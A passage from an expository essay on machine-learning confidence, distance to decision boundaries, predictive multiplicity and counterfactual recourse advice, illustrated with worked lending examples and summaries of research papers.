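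Three years earlier, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) had tested this using a measure called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. On MNIST, the AUROC was 97% even though the network's mistakes had an average softmax score of 86%, because correct outputs nearly always scored higher still. The AUROC was 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on film reviews.

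A softmax score of 98% is weak evidence on its own that an output is right, but comparing it with the scores of other outputs is informative. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary chart outputs by their distance to a flip, the mistakes are visibly separate from the correct outputs. However, they don't compare how well distance and softmax scores rank outputs by how likely they are to be right.

### From a distance to a probability

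Even a measure that ranks outputs well does not by itself give the chance that a particular output is right. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and someone chooses a cutoff that divides them into near and far:

| Distance to a flip | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 18 | 147 | 10.9% |
| Far | 2 | 833 | 0.24% |

The cutoff catches 90% of the mistakes, and a near output is about 45 times as likely to be wrong as a far one. But 89% of the near outputs are still right, so being near the boundary is a better reason to check an output than to reject it.

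The percentages also depend on how often the model errs. Suppose it makes 200 mistakes instead of 20, while the cutoff still catches 90% of mistakes and flags 15% of correct outputs. Then 180 wrong and 120 right outputs are near the boundary, so 60% of the near outputs and 2.9% of the far ones are wrong. The same distance can therefore go with a different chance of error, so someone has to check a sample of outputs against the truth to turn a distance into a probability.

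A distance cutoff that works for one network may be useless for another. Yan and Weng measured the median distance to the boundary, in ten-thousandths of a unit, for three versions of the same network. They trained one in the standard way and another with adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. They trained the third in the opposite way, rewarding it for being almost right.

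| Training | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 82.5% |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 82.5% |

Adversarial training made the network's outputs much more stable, but it increased the distance to a flip for both right and wrong outputs and did not make mistakes easier to spot. A typical wrong output from the adversarially trained network was farther from the boundary than a typical right output from the reversed network.

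### Distance and score in a linear model

For a linear classifier, distance to the boundary adds nothing to the ranking that the score already gives. Write the score as $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and the boundary is at $z = 0$. The score changes fastest if the input moves in the direction of $w$. A move of length $t$ in that direction changes the score by $t\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The shortest route to the boundary is therefore the one for which $t\|w\| = |z|$, and its length is

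$$d(x) = \frac{|z|}{\|w\|}$$

$\|w\|$ is the same for every case, so sorting by distance gives the same order as sorting by $|z|$. The confidence score in logistic regression, $1/(1 + e^{-|z|})$, also rises with $|z|$, so it gives that order too. The loan model in the last section had weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, so $\|w\|$ is about 1.14. The applicant with a score of −2.5 is 2.2 units from the boundary, and the newcomer with a score of −3.5 is 3.1 units away.

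Distance can still look more informative than confidence on a chart, even when the two measures contain the same information. The average distances in the tumour data differed by a factor of 4.7. In a linear model, two cases whose distances differ by the same factor, with $z = 4$ and $z = 18.7$, have confidence scores of 98.2% and just over 99.999999%. Both scores would look close to 100%, while the distances would be clearly different. Some of the contrast in the 2019 results could come from the way softmax squeezes high scores together near 100%.

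A neural network isn't linear, but its last layer usually is. Earlier layers turn the input into a list of internal features, and the last layer gives each class a weighted sum of them. In the space of those features, the distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is again a gap in scores divided by a length:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) used this relationship to prove that distance and softmax score limit each other. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, an input at least 5.07 from every boundary in feature space must have a softmax score of 90% or more, and an input within 0.42 of a boundary cannot score above 60%. This differs from the 2019 paper's account, in which distance is reliable and the score is not, although that paper measured distances between inputs rather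 than between internal features.

The formula also applies to language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list, much as a classifier chooses a class. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses an approximate version of it and reports that made-up answers tend to be closer to a boundary.

### What direct tests have found

Distance in input space can differ from the score because a network responds more steeply in some places than in others. Yan and Weng's fast estimate of this distance divides the gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival by the rate at which the gap closes as the input moves in a chosen direction. If two images have the same gap but it closes twice as fast for one, that image is half as far from the boundary. So distance helps to detect errors only if steepness is related to correctness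 among outputs with similar scores.

Yan and Weng tested distance as an error detector against the softmax score. They used networks that they had trained to place mistakes near the boundary and correct outputs far from it, which should favour distance. These are the AUROCs for the two measures on the same networks:

| Images | Network | Distance | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | **95.9%** | 93.7% |
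| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | **94.8%** | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 89.3% | **89.4%** |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 86.4% | **86.9%** |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 84.7% | **86.8%** |

Distance did better with ten classes and about equally well with a hundred. On ImageNet, which has a thousand, it did worse than the softmax score of an ordinary network. Yan and Weng write that their method beats other confidence scores in every setting, but on ImageNet this is true only when they combine their training method with the softmax score.

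They also found that, among outputs with high softmax scores, distance was a better guide than softmax to whether an output was right. A second measure would be most useful for these outputs, since people would already doubt one with a score of 55%.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a related measure that takes less computation than searching for the nearest flip. They made six mild changes to each image, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly, and combined how often the predicted class stayed the same with how little the confidence score changed. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, this stability score had an average AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for softmax confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the gap was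 smaller, at 1.6 percentage points.

Kalita and Singh prove that a change to an image can flip the output only if it moves the class scores by a large amount compared with the gap between the top two. That gap is already known from the original scores, so a stability test can add information only if scores move more for wrong outputs than for right ones with the same original scores. When they compared outputs with similar gaps, the size of the movement distinguished wrong outputs from right ones with an AUROC of 51.5%, hardly better than guessing. They conclude that stability is "mostly a re-expression of confidence".

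This does not refute Yan and Weng's result on CIFAR-10, because testing six fixed changes is a coarser measure of stability than searching for the shortest flip. Mild changes rarely flip very confident outputs, so most of these outputs get the same top score for keeping their class, whereas the distance to a flip still distinguishes among them. In both studies, most of the information in stability is already in the softmax score, and any gain from measuring stability separately is small and depends on the data.

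Kalita and Singh did find two situations in which stability was more useful than confidence. One was images with added noise, but not other kinds of damage. The other was adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to fool the network. When the alterations were very small, stability distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for softmax confidence. A figure below 50% means that the attacked images usually had the higher confidence scores. In both situations, the noise or attack had distorted the confidence score itself, so an independent check was more useful.

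### Mistakes far from the boundary

Distance to the boundary does not show whether an input resembles the data the model was trained on. The boundary of a linear classifier divides all possible inputs in two, and both sides extend without limit, so an input can be far from both the boundary and the training data. Suppose a clerk at the lender types the applicant's income as $5,000,000 instead of $50,000. The score rises from −2.5 to 245, which puts the input 216 units from the boundary, and the model approves the loan with near-perfect confidence.

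Networks make the same kind of error. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, and its average softmax score was 91%. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) gave a digit classifier 2,860 handwritten letters, which it could only misclassify. They measured how far each output was from the average output for the predicted digit. For 39% of the letters, the distance was under 0.05, where the network's outputs for real digits also cluster. One lower-case "z" was almost indistinguishable from a typical "2". Their measure uses only the softmax output, so it reproduces the network's errors.

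Deep networks handle unfamiliar inputs better than the loan example suggests. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain that a network's layers filter for features that distinguish the classes it knows. A picture of a shoe has few of the features that distinguish digits, so in a network trained on digits it tends to produce weak or unusual signals in the last layer and land near the boundaries, where confidence is low. When softmax confidence fails to flag an unfamiliar input, it is usually because the input's internal features overlap with those of the training data. The distance to the boundary in the last layer then fails too, because the network represents the input much like a familiar one.

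A model can also make stable mistakes on data that looks familiar. On a set of retinal scans, one of Kalita and Singh's networks was right only 63% of the time but kept its answer after 91% of the mild changes. This was partly because nearly half of the training scans were healthy, compared with a quarter of the test scans, and two of the three diseases were much rarer in training than in the test set.

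Yousefzadeh and O'Leary anticipated part of this problem. They suggested that a misclassified training example far from its flip point could be a sign of a data error or of a group that the training data underrepresents, but they did not test the idea. Yousefzadeh's 2023 paper builds it into a measure of ambiguity, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{\text{distance to the training data} + \varepsilon}{\text{distance to the boundary}}$$

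Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and the distance to the training data is zero for any input that is a weighted average of training examples from one class. Two inputs at the same distance from the boundary can have very different ambiguities. If both are 5 units from the boundary, but one is 0.1 units from the training data and the other is 4 units away, their ambiguities are about 0.02 and 0.8. The full version of the measure also accounts for gaps inside the training data. If a medical model has learned only from children aged 5 to 10 and adults aged 80 to 90, a 40-year-old patient falls between the two groups but resembles neither. Yousefzadeh states that the measure detects a considerable portion of mistakes, but the results section in that version of the paper is only a placeholder.

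More recent experiments suggest that distance to the training data is useful only if it captures something the softmax score does not. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined the softmax score with a simple distance, measured to the centre of a class in feature space, and found no improvement in detecting errors. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) offer a reason, which is that softmax already reflects how well the features separate the classes. Used alone, a distance that takes account of the predicted class had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than one that ignores it, but the difference fell to about 0.2 points when each was combined with the softmax score.

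Shin and Kim therefore removed the main directions in which the features vary and measured how typical the remainder was of the predicted class. Adding this measure to softmax ranked right outputs above wrong ones at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. The improvement was largest where softmax did badly. On ordinary images it could be tiny, with AUROC rising by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of one network.

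### Why the cost of recourse is a different quantity

A flip set with a high cost is not necessarily a sign that the refusal is right, because the cost of recourse counts only changes that the person can make, while the distance to the closest flip point can count any change. On census data, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed the closest flip point for a person earning more than $50,000 a year. Nobody could act on most of the changes it required, which were a different race, marital status and type of employer, and a working week of 59.8 hours instead of 60.

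The two quantities can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a lender uses logistic regression with the score

$$z = -3.6 + 6P - 2.5D$$

where $P$ is 1 if the applicant has supplied proof of income and $D$ is 1 if they have ever defaulted on a loan. The weight vector has a length of exactly 6.5. Ana has supplied the proof but once defaulted, and Ben has never defaulted but hasn't supplied the proof. The lender refuses both:

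| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Confidence score for the refusal | 52.5% | 97.3% |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Flip set | empty | supply proof of income |

(The distances treat $P$ and $D$ as ordinary numbers, although real applicants can only have 0 or 1.)

The model refused Ana with confidence close to 50%, but she has no recourse because she cannot undo a past default. It refused Ben with close to the highest confidence it can give, but he can reverse the refusal by sending in a document. If the model is calibrated, Ana's refusal is much more likely to be a mistake than Ben's.

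The two quantities differ because people are limited in what they can change and because of how distance is measured. If everyone could freely change the same features by any amount, the shortest distance to a flip in a linear model would be $|z|$ divided by the length of the weight vector for those features, and the ranking by distance would again match the ranking by score. But Ana has already made the only change available to her. Distance measured in percentiles also depends on where a person starts, so two applicants with the same score can be at very different distances from a flip.

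No measure of the model's confidence can supply this missing information. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries to derive the desirable properties of counterfactuals from a model's uncertainty, and succeeds for most of them but not for distance. How hard it is for Ben to get his document depends on Ben and his employer. If a lender sent a human reviewer only the refusals with the easiest recourse, the reviewer would see Ben's but not Ana's.

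## Would an equally good model give the same output and the same flip set?

The last two sections took the lender's model as given. But the lender could often have ended up with a different model that was just as accurate, for example by training on a slightly different sample of past customers. Models with similar accuracy can give different outputs for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. A refusal deserves less confidence if it depends on which of these models the lender happened to keep, and advice that works for one model may fail for another.

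### Two models and one applicant

Suppose the lender from the earlier example is choosing between its current model and an alternative:

$$z_A = -4 + 0.5\,I - L + 0.2\,H \qquad\qquad z_B = -2.5 + 0.2\,I - 1.5\,L + 0.4\,H$$

As before, $I$ is income in tens of thousands of dollars, $L$ late payments and $H$ years of credit history, and a score of zero or more means approval. Model B gives less weight to income and more to late payments and history. The lender tries both on four past customers:

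| Past customer | Model A | Model B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, no late payments, 4 years | 0.8, approve | 0.7, approve | repaid |
| $30,000, one late payment, 2 years | −3.1, refuse | −2.6, refuse | defaulted |
| $100,000, two late payments, 6 years | 0.2, approve | −1.1, refuse | repaid |
| $40,000, no late payments, 5 years | −1.0, refuse | 0.3, approve | repaid |

Each model predicts correctly for three of the four customers, so the lender has no reason to prefer either on accuracy. But the models disagree about two of the four.

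Now take the applicant with an income of $50,000, two late payments and five years of history. Both models give a score of −2.5, so both refuse, and with logistic regression both would have a confidence score of 92%. But they respond differently to the changes the applicant could make:

| Change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income to $100,000 | 0, approve | −1.5, refuse |
| No late payments | −0.5, refuse | 0.5, approve |
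| No late payments, income to $60,000 | 0, approve | 0.7, approve |

If the applicant doubles their income on model A's advice and the lender then switches to model B, the lender will refuse them again.

The applicant cannot learn this from model A's flip set, because the integer program that builds it uses only model A's weights and returns the same list whether or not model B exists. The program's guarantees, including a proof that someone has no recourse, apply only to model A. The program also looks for the smallest change, which usually ends on the decision boundary or just past it, where a small shift in the model can undo the approval.

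The changes in the last row of the table flip the output of both models, but they are larger than model B alone requires. On the log-percentile scale used earlier, clearing both late payments is a change of 0.41, and adding the $10,000 of income brings the total to 0.63.

### Cheap changes and changes that carry over

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, analysed this trade-off. For two models $f$ and $g$, they look for the smallest change $c$ that satisfies both:

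$$\min_{c} \|c\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+c) = +1 \ \text{ and } \ g(x+c) = +1$$

They call the extra cost of satisfying $g$ as well as $f$ the "cost of negative surprise". They also prove an upper limit on the average cost of satisfying both models. The limit rises with the average gap between the two models' scores, taken over the people whom at least one of them refuses. It does not depend directly on overall accuracy, so two models can be equally accurate and still leave refused people with a large extra cost. Because the limit applies to an average, an individual applicant cannot use it to work out how much a change of model would add to their own cost.

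The paper compares two ways of choosing a counterfactual. The methods it calls sparse look for the smallest change that flips the output. Data-supported methods look for the smallest change that also ends at a combination of features that real people have, so the change they find is never smaller than the sparse one. According to one of the paper's propositions, it is at most twice as large if the model of the data is perfect. This can't be true of every dataset. If the boundary is 1 unit away but the nearest realistic applicant on the other side is 10 units away, the data-supported change is ten times as large.

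The experiments tested whether counterfactuals generated from one model still worked on others with similar accuracy. They used the home equity data and Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on financial distress. Two of the three methods for generating counterfactuals were sparse, including Ustun and colleagues' integer program. The third was data-supported and used a neural network to model what typical records look like.

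The data-supported changes worked on other models more often than the integer program's in almost every comparison. They were also larger on both datasets, partly because of late payments. People whom the model correctly approved had mostly paid on time, so the data-supported advice tended to include fewer late payments. The integer program often left late payments as they were because that kept the total change smaller.

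Even the methods whose advice carried over more often sometimes had low success rates. When the authors moved advice from a linear model to random forests on the home equity data, roughly 15% or less of it still worked for all three methods, judging by their chart. Their definition of similar accuracy was fairly loose, since error rates could differ by five percentage points, but most people who followed the advice would still have found that it no longer worked.

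### How few training examples an output depends on

Models also differ because their training data differ. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, asked how few examples someone would have to remove from the data before training the model to flip a particular output. This is like a flip set for the training data. The person affected cannot remove those examples, but they can argue that the examples should never have counted against them.

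Retraining a model for every possible subset would take far too long, so Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of each deletion with influence functions. For a model with weights $\theta$ and $N$ training examples, deleting example $z_i$ changes the predicted probability for case $x_t$ by about

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(x_t)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

The last term is the example's pull on the weights through its training loss $L$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and its inverse converts the pull into a shift in the weights. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the probability.

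The simple version sorts the examples by $\Delta_i$ and adds up the largest effects until the predicted probability crosses the threshold. Suppose a model gives a case a probability of 0.58, the threshold is 0.50, and deleting the three most influential examples would lower the probability by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The probability falls to 0.54, then 0.51, then 0.49, so the method proposes deleting all three. A slower version starts with this set, updates the weights as if its examples were gone, recalculates the effects and looks for a smaller set within it. It usually needs two or three passes.

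These are the slower version's results for logistic regression on text features from BERT, a language model from 2018:

| Task | Training examples | Average set size | Set found | Flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 303 | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 327 | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 239 | 53% | 44% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 569 | 90% | 68% |

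(The last two columns are shares of all test cases.) On average, a set held between 1% and 5% of the training data, but many outputs depended on only tens of examples and some on just one. The model wrongly classified one favourable film review as negative, and deleting a single training example would have reversed this. That example was a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs but otherwise had little in common with the favourable one.

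For tweets, about a quarter of the proposed sets failed to flip the output after retraining. When a set does work, a smaller one may still exist, so its size is an upper limit on the size of the smallest flip set.

The size of the flip set correlated with the predicted probability, as expected, because an output near the threshold needs fewer deletions to flip. But a small deletion would also flip many confident outputs, so the number of deletions contains some information that the confidence score does not. The paper did not test whether this information helps identify wrong outputs, and it covered only regularised logistic regression. It also notes that several different sets may flip the same output, which complicates any appeal based on one of them.

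### Changes that hold across near-optimal models

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for changes that work for a whole range of good models at once. That range is the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one. Since nobody can list all of these models, the authors approximate the set with an ellipsoid around the best weights $\hat\theta$:

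$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top} H (\theta - \hat\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $H$ again describes the curvature of the training loss. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the weights can move a long way without much harm, so the ellipsoid is long in those directions. This shape makes it possible to calculate the lowest score that any model inside it gives to an altered application $x$. The method requires this lowest score to reach the threshold $t$:

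$$\hat\theta^{\top} x - \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x^{\top} H^{-1} x} \ \ge\ t$$

The square root is a safety margin. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $x^{\top} H^{-1} x$ is 12.5, the margin is 0.5, so the application must score at least 0.5 above the threshold under the best model. A change that ends on the boundary fails the test for any positive $\varepsilon$. The margin is larger for applications whose scores are uncertain given the training data, so the search tends to avoid them.

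Any change that passes the test works for every model in the ellipsoid. Turbal and colleagues also prove that the required distance grows as $\varepsilon$ does. The ellipsoid matches the Rashomon set exactly for linear models trained with squared error, but only approximately for logistic regression. For neural networks, the guarantee covers models that differ only in the last layer.

ElliCE was tested on nine datasets. A change counted as robust only if it worked for every model in a test group. The groups were built by retraining with new random seeds or by disturbing a trained network's weights in two different ways. On the home equity data, all of ElliCE's changes were robust in all three tests. For T:Rex, an earlier method, 83% were robust with new seeds, but 1% and 0% with disturbed weights. Part of ElliCE's advantage came from requiring people to make larger changes, with average distances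 of 3.5 to 5.1, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 for T:Rex.

### Using agreement among retrained models

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, replace the ellipsoid with models that they actually train. Their method has four steps:

1. Train 40 versions of the model on random resamples of the training data.
2. For each person in the training data, average the 40 probabilities of approval. This average is the consensus.
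3. Train a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that estimates how common a combination of features is, to do so for each level of consensus.
4. Search for the smallest change that ends at a reasonably common combination of features for a consensus of at least $\gamma$, which the user chooses.

The authors then trained 30 new models on data that neither the original model nor the 40 versions had used, and measured the share that accepted each change. On the home equity data, with neural networks, the results were:

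| Method | Average size of change | New models that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar method without consensus | 1.79 | 65% |
| Consensus of at least 0.7 | 2.20 | 93% |
| Consensus of at least 0.8 | 2.56 | 97% |
| Consensus of at least 0.9 | 3.25 | 98% |

Most of the benefit came with the first step up in distance. The problem was worse for logistic regression on the same data. RobX, an existing method, found changes at its default setting that always worked on the original model but worked on only 43% of the new models. Requiring a consensus of at least 0.7 raised this to 99.9%, but the average size of the changes grew from 1.3 to 3.4.

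Unlike ElliCE, this method has no formal guarantee. It depends on the flow being accurate and on the 40 models covering the kind of retraining that later happens. The authors describe $\gamma$ as the minimum share of models that should agree, but the consensus is the models' average probability, not the share that agree. If all 40 models give a probability of 0.7, the consensus is 0.7 and all 40 approve. If 28 give 1 and 12 give 0, the consensus is also 0.7, but 12 refuse.

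### One change for a fixed list of models

A lender may be choosing between quite different types of model, such as a logistic regression and a neural network, which no single ellipsoid can contain. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, therefore starts from a finite list of competing models $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ and a budget $\delta$ for how far the person can move:

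$$\min_{x}\ \max_{i}\ \ell\bigl(h_i(x), 1\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{cost}(x_0, x) \le \delta$$

The loss $\ell$ is high when a model gives the altered application $x$ a low probability of approval. The formula therefore selects the manageable change that does best with the least favourable model.

The algorithm, ORPM, treats this as a game. It first gives all the models equal weight and finds the best change within the allowed limit for their weighted average. It then raises the weight of the models on which that change worked least well, and repeats, usually for 200 rounds. If the loss is convex, the average of the changes it tried is close to the best possible change.

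The proven limit on the error is loose: with 24 models and 200 rounds, it is about 0.25 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1, even if every search is perfect. More rounds rarely improved the results, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The proof also holds only if each search comes close to the best overall answer, which Jabbari's searches for neural networks do not ensure. Even a perfect solution does not guarantee approval, because some people have no change they could realistically make that satisfies every model.

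Jabbari measured how multiplicity affects recourse by training 24 linear models on the German credit data and limiting each person's change to a size of 2, measured in standard deviations. On average across the models, 92.5% of people had a change within this limit that would get them approved. When every model had to approve them, 64.4% had such a change if it could differ from model to model, and 57.2% had a single change that worked for all 24. ORPM found such a single change for 57.1%.

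The largest drop, from 92.5% to 64.4%, comes from people who have recourse within the budget under some of the models but not others, rather than from conflicting advice. For these people, the lender's choice of model determines whether they can change their outcome within that budget. Raising the budget to 5 mostly solved the problem on this dataset, with ORPM succeeding for 99.7% of people.

A list of models protects people only against the models on it. Jabbari compared ORPM with ElliCE on the 24 linear models and on 50 others drawn from an ellipsoid like the one ElliCE uses. The table gives the percentage of people whose change worked for every model in the group:

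| Data | Budget | ORPM, listed | ORPM, new | ElliCE, listed | ElliCE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish bankruptcies | 2 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| German credit | 2 | 57.0 | 35.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 5 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 89.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |

ORPM matched or beat ElliCE on new models for four of the six datasets in the full comparison, even though the new models came from the kind of set ElliCE is meant to cover. But on Give Me Some Credit, ORPM's advice worked for every listed model and never for all 50 new ones.

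The smallest change did worst. In a separate test with neural networks, Jabbari computed the shortest change that 12 networks would all accept. This change often did as well as ORPM's on those 12, but at most 2% of people got a change that also worked for 50 new networks. A change that only just satisfies 12 models has the same weakness as one that only just satisfies a single model.

### Adding a conformal guarantee

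The methods described so far test whether a change would also flip the output of other models. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the true outcome is clear in the part of the data where the changed input falls. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one.

Suppose a lender holds out 99 past customers from training. It gives each one an error score, which is low when the model assigned a high probability to what actually happened and high when it assigned a low one. For a 90% guarantee, the lender takes the 90th lowest of the 99 scores as a cutoff $q$. For a new applicant, it keeps every label whose error score would be at or below $q$. The resulting set might contain "would repay" alone, or both "would repay" and "would default". For applicants drawn from the same population as the 99, the set contains the true label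 at least 90% of the time.

CONFEX looks for the smallest change after which the set contains only the desired label. With two classes and a positive $q$, this amounts to another safety margin. If $q$ is 0.8 and the model's score is in log-odds, the application must score above 0.8 rather than just reach zero.

Bilkhoo and colleagues point out that this simple version loses its guarantee. Conformal prediction assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the set-aside cases, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. A counterfactual isn't exchangeable with them, because a search chose it for being close to the boundary and barely acceptable. In their illustration, the simple version chose a point with no data nearby.

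They solve this by calculating a separate cutoff, $q$, for each small group of similar people. A tree divides the set-aside cases into these groups. If a candidate is too far from the middle of its group, the method keeps every label, so the search can never choose it. The 90% guarantee then applies within each group to people who arrive there at random, but still not to the exact point that the search picks. They note that an exact guarantee of that kind is impossible for continuous features without further assumptions.

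The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of the clear-cut answers are right. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 80 get both labels and 20 get only "would repay". The sets with both labels are always correct, so up to 10 of the other 20 people could default without breaking the 90% guarantee.

The authors checked coverage on real test cases, whose true labels were known, and selected them the way CONFEX selects counterfactuals. On California housing data, the simple version fell short of its coverage target, while the neighbourhood version reached or came close to it when the neighbourhoods were small. At a 99% target with small neighbourhoods, no test case had a clear-cut label.

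On the German data with a neural network, the average distance rose from 1.69 for the nearest flip to 2.58 for CONFEX, and a plausibility score based on an outlier test rose from 0.50 to 1.00. These figures are for the neighbourhood size that gave the best plausibility, so they may somewhat overstate how well CONFEX performs. The CONFEX paper does not test whether the changes still flip the output after retraining, and its guarantee doesn't cover this.

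### Should uncertainty replace distance?

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that the search for counterfactuals should rest mainly on uncertainty. It objects that standard distance formulas are arbitrary and may not reflect which people the model treats as similar.

The argument separates two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, as when some people with identical records repay and others default. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is right, usually because there are too few similar cases. More cases can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. With a group of $m$ models, where $h_i(x)$ is the set of class probabilities from model $i$ and $\mathrm{ENT}$ is entropy, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are, the formulas are

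$$\text{total} = \mathrm{ENT}\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i(x)\Bigr), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathrm{ENT}\bigl(h_i(x)\bigr)$$

and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them. Take two applicants and ten models:

| Probability of repayment | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five give 0.9 and five give 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

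All the models give roughly even odds for the first applicant's outcome. For the second, the prediction depends on which model the lender uses, so epistemic uncertainty is a way to measure predictive multiplicity for one person. Neither the average probability nor a single model's output would show this difference between the applicants.

The paper's search raises the probability of the desired class while lowering both kinds of uncertainty around the new point. One version uses only uncertainty, and another also penalises distance. The paper compares both versions with four existing methods on nine datasets, using groups of 20 neural networks.

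On the home equity data, the uncertainty-only version reached an average probability of 98% for the desired class, at a distance of 5.4. Adding the distance penalty cut the distance to 2.6, but the probability fell to 66%. FACE, an existing method that picks counterfactuals from real cases, reached 60% at a distance of 2.3. On a bank dataset, the uncertainty-only version recommended changes with an average distance of 170, compared with 2.1 with the distance penalty.

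The case for using uncertainty is therefore stronger than the case for dropping distance. It is sensible to require that a change end where uncertainty is low, but advice is useless if the change is too large to make. The paper also argues that low uncertainty should make counterfactuals more robust, but none of its six measures tests them on retrained models. The results of Kostrzewa and colleagues provide some evidence for this claim, since changes that ended where 40 models agreed were much more likely to work for new models.

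Estimates of uncertainty also depend on the type of model, and linear models can agree even where there are no data. Models A and B disagreed about two of the lender's four past customers, but if a clerk mistyped the applicant's income as $5,000,000, as in the earlier example, both would approve the applicant with near-perfect confidence. A measure of uncertainty based on their disagreement would give no warning.

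## What can a refused person conclude from a flip set?

If the lender keeps its model and every item in the flip set works, the applicant knows some changes that would reverse the refusal. The applicant cannot conclude from this that the listed features are the reasons for the refusal, or that changing them would make the applicant more likely to repay a loan.

### The main reason can be missing

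Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that the actions in a flip set do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) give the example of a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan mainly because they are close to retirement. They would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger. Since applicants can't change their age, the recourse advice is to owe $50,000 less and earn $20,000 a year more.

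Some made-up weights show how this happens. Let the score be

$$z = -1 + 0.5\,I - 0.2\,D - 3\,S$$

where $I$ is income and $D$ is debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and $S$ is 1 for anyone over 60 and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves scores of zero or more. A typical approved applicant scores 1, and the 65-year-old scores −2:

| Feature | Typical approved applicant | 65-year-old | Effect on the score | Advice |
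|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 65 | −3.0 | none |
| Income | $60,000 | $70,000 | +0.5 | earn $20,000 more |
| Debt | $50,000 | $75,000 | −0.5 | owe $50,000 less |

The differences in income and debt cancel out, so age accounts for the whole 3-point gap. Age can never appear in the flip set because it is immutable. Income does appear, even though this applicant already earns more than the typical approved one. A feature gets into a flip set because changing it is possible and easy enough, whether or not it counted against the person. To reach the threshold, the 65-year-old would need an income of $90,000 and debts of $25,000, much better finances than the typical approved applicant has, and the flip set doesn't show that age is the reason.

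A list of reasons has its own weakness, because it depends on who the refused person is compared with. If a 65-year-old were compared with another 65-year-old, age would contribute nothing to the difference in the model's output.

The model's weights cannot show whether a change makes someone more likely to repay. Paying off $50,000 of debt out of earnings probably does. If the applicant pays it off with an unreported loan from a relative, the credit record improves and the output flips, but the applicant owes as much as before. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, mention a hiring tool that favoured applicants named Jared. An applicant could flip its output by changing their name to Jared, but this would not make them better at the job.

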